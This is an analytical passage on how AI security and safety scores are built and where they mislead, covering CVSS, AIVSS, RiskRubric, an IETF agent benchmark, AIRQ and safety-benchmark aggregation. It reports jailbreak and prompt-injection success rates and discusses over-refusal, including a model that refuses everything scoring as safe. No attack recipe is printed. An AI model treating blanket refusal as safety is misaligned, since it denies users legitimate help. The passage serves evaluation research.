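A more basic objection is that severity labels form only an ordinal scale. Critical is worse than high, but the labels don't specify how much worse. Promptfoo makes each step between labels worth one point. A critical weakness that simple attacks exploit 10% of the time then scores 7.12, while a high one that they exploit 50% of the time scores 7.40 and is ranked first for repair. If high were worth 2.5 points instead of 3, the high weakness would score 6.90 and rank below the critical one. Both sets of points preserve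 the order of the labels, so the labels give no reason to prefer one set over the other.

Security researchers have made this objection to CVSS itself for years. CVSS dates from 2005, and CyberScoop reports that it is now in its fourth version under the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). In version 3, an assessor chooses a level for each of eight properties of a flaw, such as how much access an attacker needs and how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, and an equation turns the levels into a number. According to an analysis at dotat.at, there are 2,592 possible combinations but only 101 possible scores, so each score covers about 26 combinations on average, and the scores cluster towards the middle of the scale.

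Much of the criticism came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a message on the Dailydave security mailing list, discusses the institute's paper *Towards Improving CVSS* and describes CVSS as a buggy way of compressing complex qualitative data onto a number line. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports another complaint from the institute, that too many organisations use the base score, which rates the flaw itself, to determine the risk they face. *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), a post on daniel.haxx.se by a maintainer of internet transfer software, makes a similar complaint. The software runs in countless environments, and a flaw that is serious in one can be irrelevant in another, yet a single score has to cover both.

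These critics knew the system well. In *Desperately Seeking Severity*, Manion (2017) described himself as a contributor to CVSS and a member of the group that maintains it. He later co-authored *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021), which took up the subject in a professional journal. The institute's vulnerability team, CERT/CC, has since set out design goals for an alternative that avoids the problem by using numbers only when they are justified. It takes qualitative inputs and produces a decision about what to do.

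The main defense of CVSS is that its equation encodes expert judgment rather than simply adding up labels. Its designers assigned each of a set of real flaws to one of five severity levels, set a target range of scores for each level, and then looked for an equation that put the flaws in the right ranges. The equation contains odd-looking numbers because those numbers fit the targets. On this account, CVSS should be judged by how accurately its formula captures expert opinion.

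Mell, Spring and colleagues tested that in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022). Spring was also the first author of the 2021 criticism. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS judged the relative severity of 66 combinations of properties, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers merged the judgements by a voting procedure, then looked for scores that agreed completely with the merged judgements while staying as close as possible to the CVSS scores. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Mell and colleagues concluded that people can use the equation without understanding how it works internally.

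This is a good answer to the charge that the equation is arbitrary, but a much weaker one to the other complaints. The test shows that the scores largely preserve the experts' ordering, but not that the step from 5 to 6 means the same as the step from 9 to 10, which averaging requires. The experts also belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement from outsiders would be. Even a sound equation gives inconsistent scores if people disagree about its inputs.

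People who rate the severity of flaws often disagree, even with their own earlier ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, who assessed flaws of several common types. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% rated the severity of the same flaws differently than they had the first time. Most users knew the system had problems but still considered it useful.

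Scores for AI weaknesses resemble CVSS scores and use the same bands, but the evidence for CVSS doesn't automatically apply to them. Promptfoo's documentation reports no comparable test of its points. A vendor could run one by asking experienced red-teamers to rank a few dozen findings and checking whether the formula puts them in the same order.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a draft by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The draft rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four properties: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of cyberattack it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The ratings combine into a label from low to critical, but the first property sets both a floor and a ceiling for the label,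 so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should not become critical merely because it is easy to find. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

### AIVSS, a severity score for agents

OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act. In OWASP's example, a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security vendor Spektion still gives 0.8 as the version in mid-2026.

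An assessor first gives the flaw a CVSS score, using version 4.0. The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, each scoring 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The factors are:

- autonomy
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory
- changing identity
- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

If *C* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of the ten factors, then

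AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

The part in square brackets adds a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, depending on how agent-like the system is. *T* reflects how far attackers have got. It is 1.00 if they are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is theoretical. OWASP's default is 0.97, partly because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can reuse. *M* reflects the defences, and is 1.00 if they are weak or absent (the default), 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

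Suppose the leak in the example audit has a CVSS score of 7.0. The agent sends email without asking anyone and takes instructions in ordinary language, so it might score 1 on each of those factors. It might score 0.5 on tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 on the rest, which gives *F* = 4.5. With the default values of *T* and *M*, the result is 7.0 + 3.0 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 8.3, which is rated high. If the assessor accepts that the company has partial defences, the score falls to 6.9, which is rated medium.

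Because the part in brackets cannot exceed 10, the defence multiplier limits the score to 6.7 if the assessor judges the defences strong and to 8.3 if they are judged partial. A flaw therefore cannot reach high severity with strong defences, or critical severity with partial ones. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a minimum for the risk, but in its own example of tool misuse, strong defences would lower the AIVSS score from 9.9 to 6.6, well below the CVSS score of 9.4. OWASP says that the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences is provisional, and that the framework's designers agreed on it and intend to adjust it when they have data.

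When defences are weak, AIVSS scores cluster near the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten worked scenarios, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical, three high, three medium and one low. The AIVSS scores for the same scenarios run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high. This narrower spread gives developers less help in deciding which problem to fix first.

The score rises most in a scenario where an attacker slowly shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors sum to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the total is 7.1. In the same agent, even a flaw with a CVSS score of zero would get 6.3. Most of the 7.1 describes the agent's design and would be there for almost any flaw the auditor found, so someone who reads it as the severity of a particular attack will misunderstand it. OWASP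 reasonably recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the individual flaw.

OWASP says that equal differences between AIVSS scores do not represent equal differences in harm, and it tells assessors to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. Yet the formula adds up ten ordinal ratings, treating a half rating on one factor as equal to a half rating on any other. The severity bands have the same problem. OWASP considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses a boundary, but treats 7.0 and 8.9 as equivalent.

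OWASP warns most firmly against averaging AIVSS scores across findings, because the average would be meaningless. The project is also working on decision trees, modeled on CERT/CC's approach, that would turn severity bands into decisions about what to fix.

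## Category weights and averages

Pass rates are easier to average than severity scores because they share a unit, the percentage of attacks withstood. The example audit's overall pass rate of 96% is the equally weighted average of its four category scores (90, 98, 100 and 96) only because the auditor ran 50 cases in each category. If the auditor had run 150 prompt-injection cases and the agent had still withstood 90% of them, the overall rate would be 282 out of 300, or 94%. An issuer has to score each category separately and choose the weights if it doesn't want the number of cases to determine them.

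### Three kinds of average

Let *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ be the category scores and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ their weights, which add up to 1. An issuer can combine them in at least three ways:

arithmetic mean = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

geometric mean = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*ₙ^*w*ₙ

harmonic mean = 1 / (*w*₁/*x*₁ + *w*₂/*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ/*x*ₙ)

The three averages are the same when all the scores are equal. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is the highest and the harmonic mean the lowest, and the gap grows as the scores move apart. The table shows the example agent with equal weights, first with its real prompt-injection score of 90 and then with two lower scores. The other three scores stay at 98, 100 and 96.

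| Prompt-injection score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| 40 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 71.9 |
| 10 | 76.0 | 55.4 | 30.6 |

For the real audit, the choice of mean makes almost no difference. It matters a great deal for an agent that withstands only one in ten injection attacks, which still scores 76 under the arithmetic mean. If the agent withstood none, the arithmetic mean would be 73.5 and the geometric mean zero. The harmonic formula would divide by zero, so an issuer that uses it needs a rule for that case, and the natural rule is to set the result to zero.

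### A weight is a rate of exchange

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote for people who rank countries, explains that a weight in an average sets how much of one quality makes up for the loss of another. Most people instead read a weight as a measure of importance.

Suppose a new version of the example agent fails seven prompt-injection attacks instead of five, but passes both harmful-content cases it used to fail. Its injection score drops from 90 to 86, its harmful-content score rises from 96 to 100, and with equal weights the composite stays at 96. The agent now gives two fewer rude or dangerous replies but allows two more successful injections, either of which could be another leak of customer records. Whoever chose equal weights accepted this exchange in advance, probably without realizing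 it.

In an arithmetic mean, one extra point in category *i* makes up for a loss of *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ points in category *j*, whatever the scores are. In a geometric mean, the rate for small changes is (*w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ) × (*x*ⱼ/*x*ᵢ), so a point is worth more where the score is low. The harmonic mean squares the second factor. According to the handbook, countries with low scores prefer an arithmetic mean to a geometric one, but the geometric mean gives them more reason to improve their weakest area. The same should hold for AI vendors.

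Equal weights are also a choice. According to the OECD handbook, they imply that every component is worth the same, and they can hide a lack of evidence for any other weighting. An issuer could get more meaningful weights by asking buyers how many extra harmful replies they would tolerate to prevent one successful injection. Some buyers will say they would not accept any number. No set of weights in an ordinary average can express that answer, and for such cases the handbook recommends methods that do not let a high score in one category offset a low score in another.

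### RiskRubric

RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's letter grade for models, rests on six "pillars". As Sima describes them, they are:

- transparency, which covers published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms
- reliability, or how much a model's answers vary when testers repeat a question
- security, which covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and the execution of hostile code
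- privacy, including leaks from the training data
- safety, which covers harmful content
- reputation, meaning the model's history and whether it has improved

At launch, the process used more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial ones. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, adds that it also draws on open-source intelligence (public information about the model). Each pillar gets its own rating alongside the overall letter, which is useful because Sima's announcement gives no weights. Without them, a buyer can't work out how far a good reputation makes up for weak security in the overall letter.

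A draft extension for agents, dated March 2026, does give weights. It adds four categories, weighted 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, and it combines two composites with a harmonic mean. If one composite is 95 and the other 40, the arithmetic mean is 67.5 and the harmonic mean is

2 × 95 × 40 / (95 + 40) = 56.3

At these scores, one extra point on the lower composite raises the result as much as about 5.6 points on the higher one. Raising the 95 to 100 would bring the result only to 57.1. This design makes sense if the issuer believes strength on one side should not make up for weakness on the other.

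The harmonic mean has two drawbacks. Errors in the lower score affect it more than they affect the arithmetic mean. If faulty judging lowered the 40 to 35, the arithmetic mean would fall by 2.5 points and the harmonic mean by 5.1. The harmonic mean also does not correct for a weak category within a composite. If a composite is the weighted arithmetic mean of the four categories, an agent that scores zero in the lowest-weighted category and 100 in the other three gets 85. If its other composite is 100, the harmonic mean is 91.9.

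These weights may not be in use. The live part of RiskRubric is the report card for models, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes as scored daily on the original six pillars. For agents, the alliance released two documents on 4 June 2026 that do not match the March draft. *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) extends the scheme to agents and to MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools and data. It still has six pillars, but one of them, Excessive Agency, is new. *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) calculates risk from impact, likelihood and attack success rates.

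The Cloud Security Alliance has also moved away from a single set of weights, which it says in its account of the update is hard to justify because different types of service carry different risks. It is adding outside testers, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, and a confidence index that shows how much evidence supports a score. Varying the weights by type of service is reasonable, but it means that a score of 80 no longer reflects the same trade-offs for a model as for an agent.

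### A scheme whose weights add up to 102%

Meiling Chen of China Mobile presented a scoring scheme for AI agents in a set of slides, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, at IETF 126, a 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. Each metric's score is its pass rate multiplied by 100, and the final score is a weighted sum of the average metric scores in four dimensions. The weights are 23% for the foundation model, 27% for interaction security, 25% for operational security and 27% for basic security (infrastructure, privacy and the supply chain). They add up to 102%, so a system that passed every test would score 102 out of 100.

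The slides are based on an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that expires after six months. The draft, also titled *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), requires the weights to add up to 100%. Its two worked examples meet this requirement but use different weights. One is for OpenClaw, an agent that can run software on its user's computer, and the other is for Hermes, an agent with long-term memory that can run code.

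| Dimension | OpenClaw score | OpenClaw weight | Hermes score | Hermes weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-native | 25 | 23% | 28.57 | 23% |
| Interaction | 26.68 | 27% | 7.41 | 25% |
| Operational | 0 | 23% | 96.67 | 25% |
| Basic | 9.53 | 27% | 91.67 | 27% |
| Composite | 15.53 | | 57.3 | |

The weights on the slide are the larger of the two in every row, so the 102% may come from merging the two sets.

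Chen's final scores also differ, at 9.09 for OpenClaw and 57.06 for Hermes. For OpenClaw, much of the gap probably comes from the model-native score, which the draft puts at 25 even though both metrics listed under that heading scored zero. A dimension score of zero would make the composite 9.78, much closer to the 9.09 on Chen's slide. Han and colleagues class both agents as high risk, and none of these discrepancies changes that.

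The draft lets evaluators adjust the weights to the type of agent, the business setting, the risks and the regulations that apply. It doesn't explain why OpenClaw and Hermes have different weights. Each agent scores higher with its own weights than with the other's. OpenClaw would get 15.0 with Hermes's weights, and Hermes would get 55.6 with OpenClaw's. The differences in score are small and may be accidental, but an issuer that picks weights for each product after seeing the results can favour the dimensions in which that product did well. Fixing the weights for each type of product before testing would prevent this.

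A metric's weight also depends, less visibly, on how many metrics are in its dimension, because all metrics within a dimension count equally. The evaluators used two operational metrics for OpenClaw and ten for Hermes, so sandbox isolation, which keeps an agent's code away from the rest of the computer, makes up 11.5% of OpenClaw's composite and 2.5% of Hermes's.

Hermes is a real example of compensation. It failed almost every interaction test, including direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, yet its high operational and basic scores bring its composite to 57.3. The same scores and weights give 37.9 with a geometric mean and 21.1 with a harmonic mean. But either of these means would give OpenClaw a composite of zero because its operational score is zero, and its developers could fix every problem in the other three dimensions without changing that result.

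### Why spread matters as much as weight

A category in which all products score about the same has little effect on their ranking, even if the issuer weights it heavily. Suppose several products score between 96 and 99 on data leakage and between 60 and 90 on prompt injection. If each category counts for half the overall score, leakage can separate two products by at most 1.5 points, and injection by up to 15. Leakage would need about 91% of the weight to separate products as much as injection does. A category's influence on the ranking is roughly proportional to its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, but readers usually see only the weight.

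Some issuers even out the spreads by rescaling each category, so that the worst product tested gets 0 and the best gets 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Statisticians call this min-max scaling. The OECD handbook notes that it stretches measures whose values lie close together and so increases their effect on the composite. In the example above, the leakage scores of 96 and 99 would become 0 and 100. If each product faced 100 leakage tests, a single failed test would lower its rescaled leakage score by 33 points. This seems a poor choice, because the products hardly differed on leakage, which was a good reason for it to have little influence.

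Rescaling also makes each product's score depend on which others the issuer tested. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, attacked twelve language models, mostly older or small ones, with 400 harmful requests. He sent each request first in plain form and then inside a published jailbreak. An appendix gives each model a composite safety score. It is the geometric mean of four rescaled measures:

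- the attack success rate with jailbreaks
- the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
- the rise in the success rate from plain requests to jailbreaks
- the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 100, although 9.4% of the jailbreaks worked on it, because it was the best of the twelve models on every measure. This method gives the best model 100 however vulnerable it is.

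Jailbreaks succeeded 25.4% of the time against Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Rescaling that one result within different groups of Pal's models gives four very different scores:

| Models compared | Range of success rates | Phi-3.5-mini's rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| The six small models | 25.4% to 70.8% | 100 |
| All twelve | 9.4% to 70.8% | 74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini and the six large models | 9.4% to 41.0% | 49 |
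| The same group without Mixtral-8x7B | 9.4% to 25.4% | 0 |

In the last group the geometric mean would make Phi-3.5-mini's whole composite zero. In Pal's full pool it is about 78.

Changing the pool can reverse the order of two products whose own scores stay the same. Suppose product A scores 90 on injection and 80 on leakage, and product B scores 84 and 90. If the only other product tested scores 50 and 70, the rescaled averages are 75 for A and 92.5 for B. If the third product instead scores 80 and 40, A gets 90 and B gets 70. The order reverses because the third product changes how many rescaled points each original point is worth in each category.

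Pal labels his composite as descriptive only, which is fair because it works as a profile of those twelve models on that occasion. For a grade that buyers will read months later, an issuer should either rescale to fixed endpoints or not rescale at all. Pass rates already run from 0 to 100, so they don't need rescaling.

### Counting the same thing twice

Two of Pal's four measures, the jailbreak rate and the rise in the success rate, are nearly the same. The rise is the jailbreak rate minus the plain rate, and because the plain rates were low for most models, it closely follows the jailbreak rate. The correlation between the two is 0.996. Pal acknowledges that the composite therefore counts the attack success rate twice. Each measure has a weight of 25%, so about half of the total weight falls on one quantity.

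Counting both overlapping measures instead of one lowers Mixtral-8x7B's composite score from roughly 62 to about 58, because the model does worse on those two measures than on the share of unclear replies.

Security audits can easily do the same thing. If the auditor had filed the example agent's leak of customer records under data leakage and tool misuse as well as prompt injection, the scores for those two categories would have dropped to 96.1 and 98.0, and the composite from 96 to 95. Although the leak was the worst of the eight failures, counting it three times is an odd way to record its severity, because a trivial failure that fit the same three categories would also be counted three times.

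Two categories can be highly correlated and still measure different things. The OECD handbook gives the example of an index of how ready businesses were for electronic trade. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. An analyst could treat these as one measure or as two steps in adopting a technology. The handbook recommends considering what the measures are meant to capture as well as the statistics. Similarly, models that resist jailbreaks well may also resist prompt injection well, but a buyer whose agent reads email from strangers has reason to want both scores.

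### Testing whether a ranking depends on the weights

Consider two agents, P and Q, that an auditor has tested on the same cases.

| Category | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 92 | 80 |
| Data leakage | 96 | 88 |
| Tool misuse | 94 | 90 |
| Harmful content | 70 | 98 |

A company that wants an internal assistant with access to its files and email might give harmful content 10% of the weight and the other three categories 30% each, because its staff are unlikely to ask for harmful content and a leak would be expensive. P then scores 91.6 and Q scores 87.2. A company deploying a chatbot for teenagers might give harmful content 40% and the others 20% each, in which case P scores 84.4 and Q scores 90.8. Both weightings are easy to defend, and P is the better choice for the first company while Q is better for the second. A public leaderboard that uses a single weighting will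 mislead at least one of them.

Equal weights don't settle the matter either. They put Q ahead by 89 to 88. To see how fragile that lead is, let *h* be the weight on harmful content and let the other three categories share the rest equally. P's average on those three is 94 and Q's is 86, so P's lead is

(1 − *h*) × 8 − *h* × 28 = 8 − 36*h*

This is zero when *h* is about 22%. Q wins with equal weights only because 25% lies just above that figure.

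The type of average can matter as well as the weights. One method, which the handbook calls a multi-criteria approach, compares products only by which is ahead in each category, not by how much. In its simplest form, with two products, the winner is the one that leads in categories that together carry more than half the total weight. With equal weights, P wins because it leads in three of the four categories, although it loses by the arithmetic mean. The method stops a large score in one category from making up for losses in others, but it treats P's four-point lead on tool misuse as equal to its 28-point deficit on harmful content.

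An issuer can test a ranking more thoroughly by trying many weightings and recording how often each agent comes first. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, P beats Q about 52% of the time. If every category must have at least 10% of the weight, P wins about 49% of the time. Neither agent is better overall, and the issuer should say so and publish the category scores.

Weights that informed people would choose make a better test than random weights, which include some that nobody would defend, such as 97% on tool misuse. The OECD handbook describes giving each expert a fixed number of points to divide among the measures. An issuer could do this with a dozen security specialists and calculate a separate ranking for each, instead of averaging their answers into one official weighting. According to the handbook, the technique works best with no more than 10 to 12 measures, so it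 would suit the four dimensions of the IETF draft but not the 55 metrics under them.

If one product scores higher than another in every category, it ranks first with any weights and any of the three averages. Hermes doesn't meet this condition against OpenClaw because it scored lower on interaction security, but with the draft's category scores it would still rank first under about 97% of all possible weightings. If the other three categories shared the remaining weight equally, interaction security would need more than 75% of the total to put OpenClaw ahead.

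Hermes's risk level is more sensitive to the category weights than its rank is. Moving three percentage points of weight from interaction to operational security would raise its composite score from 57.3 to 60.02, just above the boundary of 60 between high and medium risk in the draft by Han and colleagues. Under that draft, however, an agent with a high-risk defect is not supposed to be rated medium, whatever its score.

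## When a composite adds unlike qualities

The weights in the last section mostly trade resistance to one kind of attack for resistance to another. Some composites also include qualities other than security, such as how much a product can do or how well its vendor documents it. A product can then score high because it is powerful, while one that is hard to attack and could do little damage can score low.

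### AIRQ and the value of power

AIRQ, the rating that Adversa AI draws up without attacking the agents, is a good case because its method is public and anyone can check the arithmetic. Automated AI systems collect public evidence, such as vendor documentation, known vulnerabilities and independent research, and score each agent's default configuration. People then review flagged results and approve the final set. The scores lie on three axes:

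- Attack surface, *A*, runs from 1 to 10 and measures how easily someone could compromise the agent. It is a weighted average of ten factors, of which the tools an agent can run (15%) and the outside data it reads (14%) count most. Published evidence of an attack on that particular product adds up to 2 points to a factor.
- Blast radius, *B*, also runs from 1 to 10 and measures the damage a compromised agent could do. Its six factors include running code, reaching the network and holding passwords.
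- Defence controls, *D*, run from 0 to 15. Five factors score up to 3 points each: input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring.

The evidence for a defence limits its score. A defence with no evidence gets 0, and one that assessors can only infer from the product's architecture gets at most 1. Detailed technical documentation from the vendor allows up to 2, and only publicly verifiable defences can get a 3.

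The composite is

AIRQ = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

Adversa AI treats 7 as the threshold for adequate defence. At *D* = 7 the fraction equals 1, so the score equals the blast radius. Weaker defences lower the fraction, and stronger ones raise it. A higher score is better, and the suggested bands run from "Critical Risk" below 3 to "Minimal Risk" at 6 and above.

An agent with *A* = 8, *B* = 9 and no defences scores 9 × 5/13 = 3.46, or "High Risk". A second agent with *A* = 2, *B* = 2 and full defences scores 2 × (30/7 + 5)/7 = 2.65, or "Critical Risk". The table adds a variant of each.

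| Agent | *A* | *B* | *D* | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, no defences | 8 | 9 | 0 | 3.46 | High Risk |
| Powerful, a few defences | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6.63 | Minimal Risk |
| Limited, full defences | 2 | 2 | 15 | 2.65 | Critical Risk |
| Same, but able to do more damage | 2 | 5 | 15 | 6.63 | Minimal Risk |

Adversa AI also assigns a band to each axis. The undefended agent is critical on all three, but its composite is only "High Risk". The limited agent is low-risk on the first two axes and minimal-risk on the third, but its composite is "Critical Risk", which would improve to "Minimal Risk" if the agent could do more damage.

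Few real agents would score 2 on attack surface. Adversa AI sets a minimum of 4.8 for any agent that reads untrusted content, can reach private data and can send data out. This combination is known as the lethal trifecta, and 98 of the 100 agents in Adversa AI's June report have it. Even at *A* = 4.8, the limited agent would score only 3.12, or "High Risk".

Adversa AI's reply is in its definition of the score, which is meant to express "AI Risk Appetite", or how much capability an organisation can adopt when defence matches exposure. The methodology says that the score penalises reduced capability even when the defences are sound. By that definition, 2.65 means the limited agent offers little capability, not that it is dangerous. The methodology also calls the bands a recommended reading aid, not a mandated classification, and tells operators to weigh the evidence for each factor.

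Adversa AI also publishes a chart that sorts agents into four quadrants by attack surface and defence. The limited agent would be a "Tight Operator", which the June report describes as the lowest-risk profile. The report acknowledges that an agent's score and quadrant can conflict, and Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* says that comparisons are meaningful only between agents in the same class and quadrant. Yet the June report also recommends using the score to rank agents and set thresholds.

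The definition is reasonable for a company deciding how much work to hand over to agents, but the bands describe a measure of usable capability in terms of risk. A buyer who sees only "Critical Risk" will reject the safer of the two agents. Naming the bands after the amount of capability an agent supports would avoid that without changing the formula.

The formula can also reward unprotected capability, which Adversa AI says it penalises, and new labels would not fix this. With no defences, the formula reduces to 5*B*/(*A* + 5). An undefended agent with *A* = *B* = 2 scores 1.43, and one with *A* = *B* = 8 scores 3.08. The second agent scores more than twice as high, although it is both easier to compromise and more harmful once compromised.

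Above *D* = 7, a wider attack surface also raises the score. Adversa AI intends this, because it counts well-defended features as an asset. But published attacks widen the attack surface too. Suppose an agent has *A* = 5.4, *B* = 6 and *D* = 10, and a researcher publishes a serious flaw in how it runs tools. The flaw could add 2 points to a factor with 15% of the weight, which would raise *A* to 6.0 and the AIRQ score from 7.34 to 7.40. The score should fall, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that. It would fall to 6.94 if the assessors also took away a defence point because the flaw got past a control.

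These calculations include the changes made in version 2.2 of the methodology, which rescaled the attack-surface score. The latest edition of the report dates from 3 June 2026, but Adversa AI's *Authors & Contributors* says the methodology evolves separately from the report, so anyone quoting an AIRQ score should give the version of both.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

AIRQ's formula at least makes its tradeoff between power and protection visible, whereas an ordinary average of safety tests can contain a similar tradeoff that nobody intended. A model can answer a request it should refuse (under-refusal) or refuse one it should answer (over-refusal). Security audits usually test only for under-refusal. If the agent in the example audit had refused every message, including those from real customers, it would have withstood all 200 attacks.

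An issuer might try to correct this by adding tests of over-refusal to the average. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show what can go wrong. They gave 192 language models eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all, and analysed the answers with item response theory, a statistical method from human testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. In their version, the probability that a model passes a question is

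1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination measures how sharply that chance rises as ability increases, so a question that cleanly separates strong models from weak ones counts for more than one that doesn't. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the answers that the benchmark rewards.

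The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately and correlated the estimates across 134 models with complete data. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order, 0 that their results are unrelated, and −1 that they rank models in opposite orders. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two were −0.67 and −0.77, so models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse harmless ones too.

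The composite therefore averages two benchmarks whose scores tend to rise together and one, OR-Bench-Hard, whose scores tend to fall as the others rise. The mean of the three pairwise correlations is (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3 = −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request raises the score, brings the mean to 0.78. The researchers also ranked the models using only 25 questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers. The correlation between this ranking and the full composite's ranking was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it.

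The reversal repairs the composite as a measurement, but what it then measures is strictness about refusing, not safety. Three invented models show the difference, with each benchmark scored from 0 to 100:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Plain average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 0 |
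| Usually tells the two apart | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 63.3 |

The reversed average ranks the useless model first. The plain average ranks the right model first here, but it gives refusing twice the weight of answering, and it gives the same score to a model that refuses everything and one that scores 66.7 on all three tests. A buyer who cares about both kinds of mistake has good reason to combine scores that tend to move in opposite directions, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any aggregate.

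The problem extends beyond refusals. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The researchers named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and found almost no correlation (0.01) between the first two. They are more confident that one factor is too few than that three is the right number. None of the eight benchmarks tests attacks on an agent's tools, so the correlations in a security audit could be quite different, and an issuer would have to measure them.

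### Capability posing as safety

Even a separate refusal score can be ambiguous. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that a record of "refused" or "answered" cannot show whether a model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. Incapacity matters most for agents, because an agent that attempts something harmful and fails may look as safe as one that declines.

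Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four agent-safety benchmarks by running them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents at work and label each record safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

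F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or 0.527. Its F1 is 0.690, which is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models that gave enough valid answers, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

F1 does not directly count safe records that are correctly recognised. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4%, yet its published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70 as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. The program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing.

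Balanced accuracy has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' R-Judge results with their scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU (general) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of safe records recognised | 0.16 | 0.07 |

On the first two metrics, then, a model's rank for risk awareness largely matches its rank for general knowledge. That isn't necessarily a fault, because spotting a dangerous action takes knowledge, and a company choosing a model to monitor its agents would want one that has it. But the same score isn't evidence that the model will behave safely when it is the agent.

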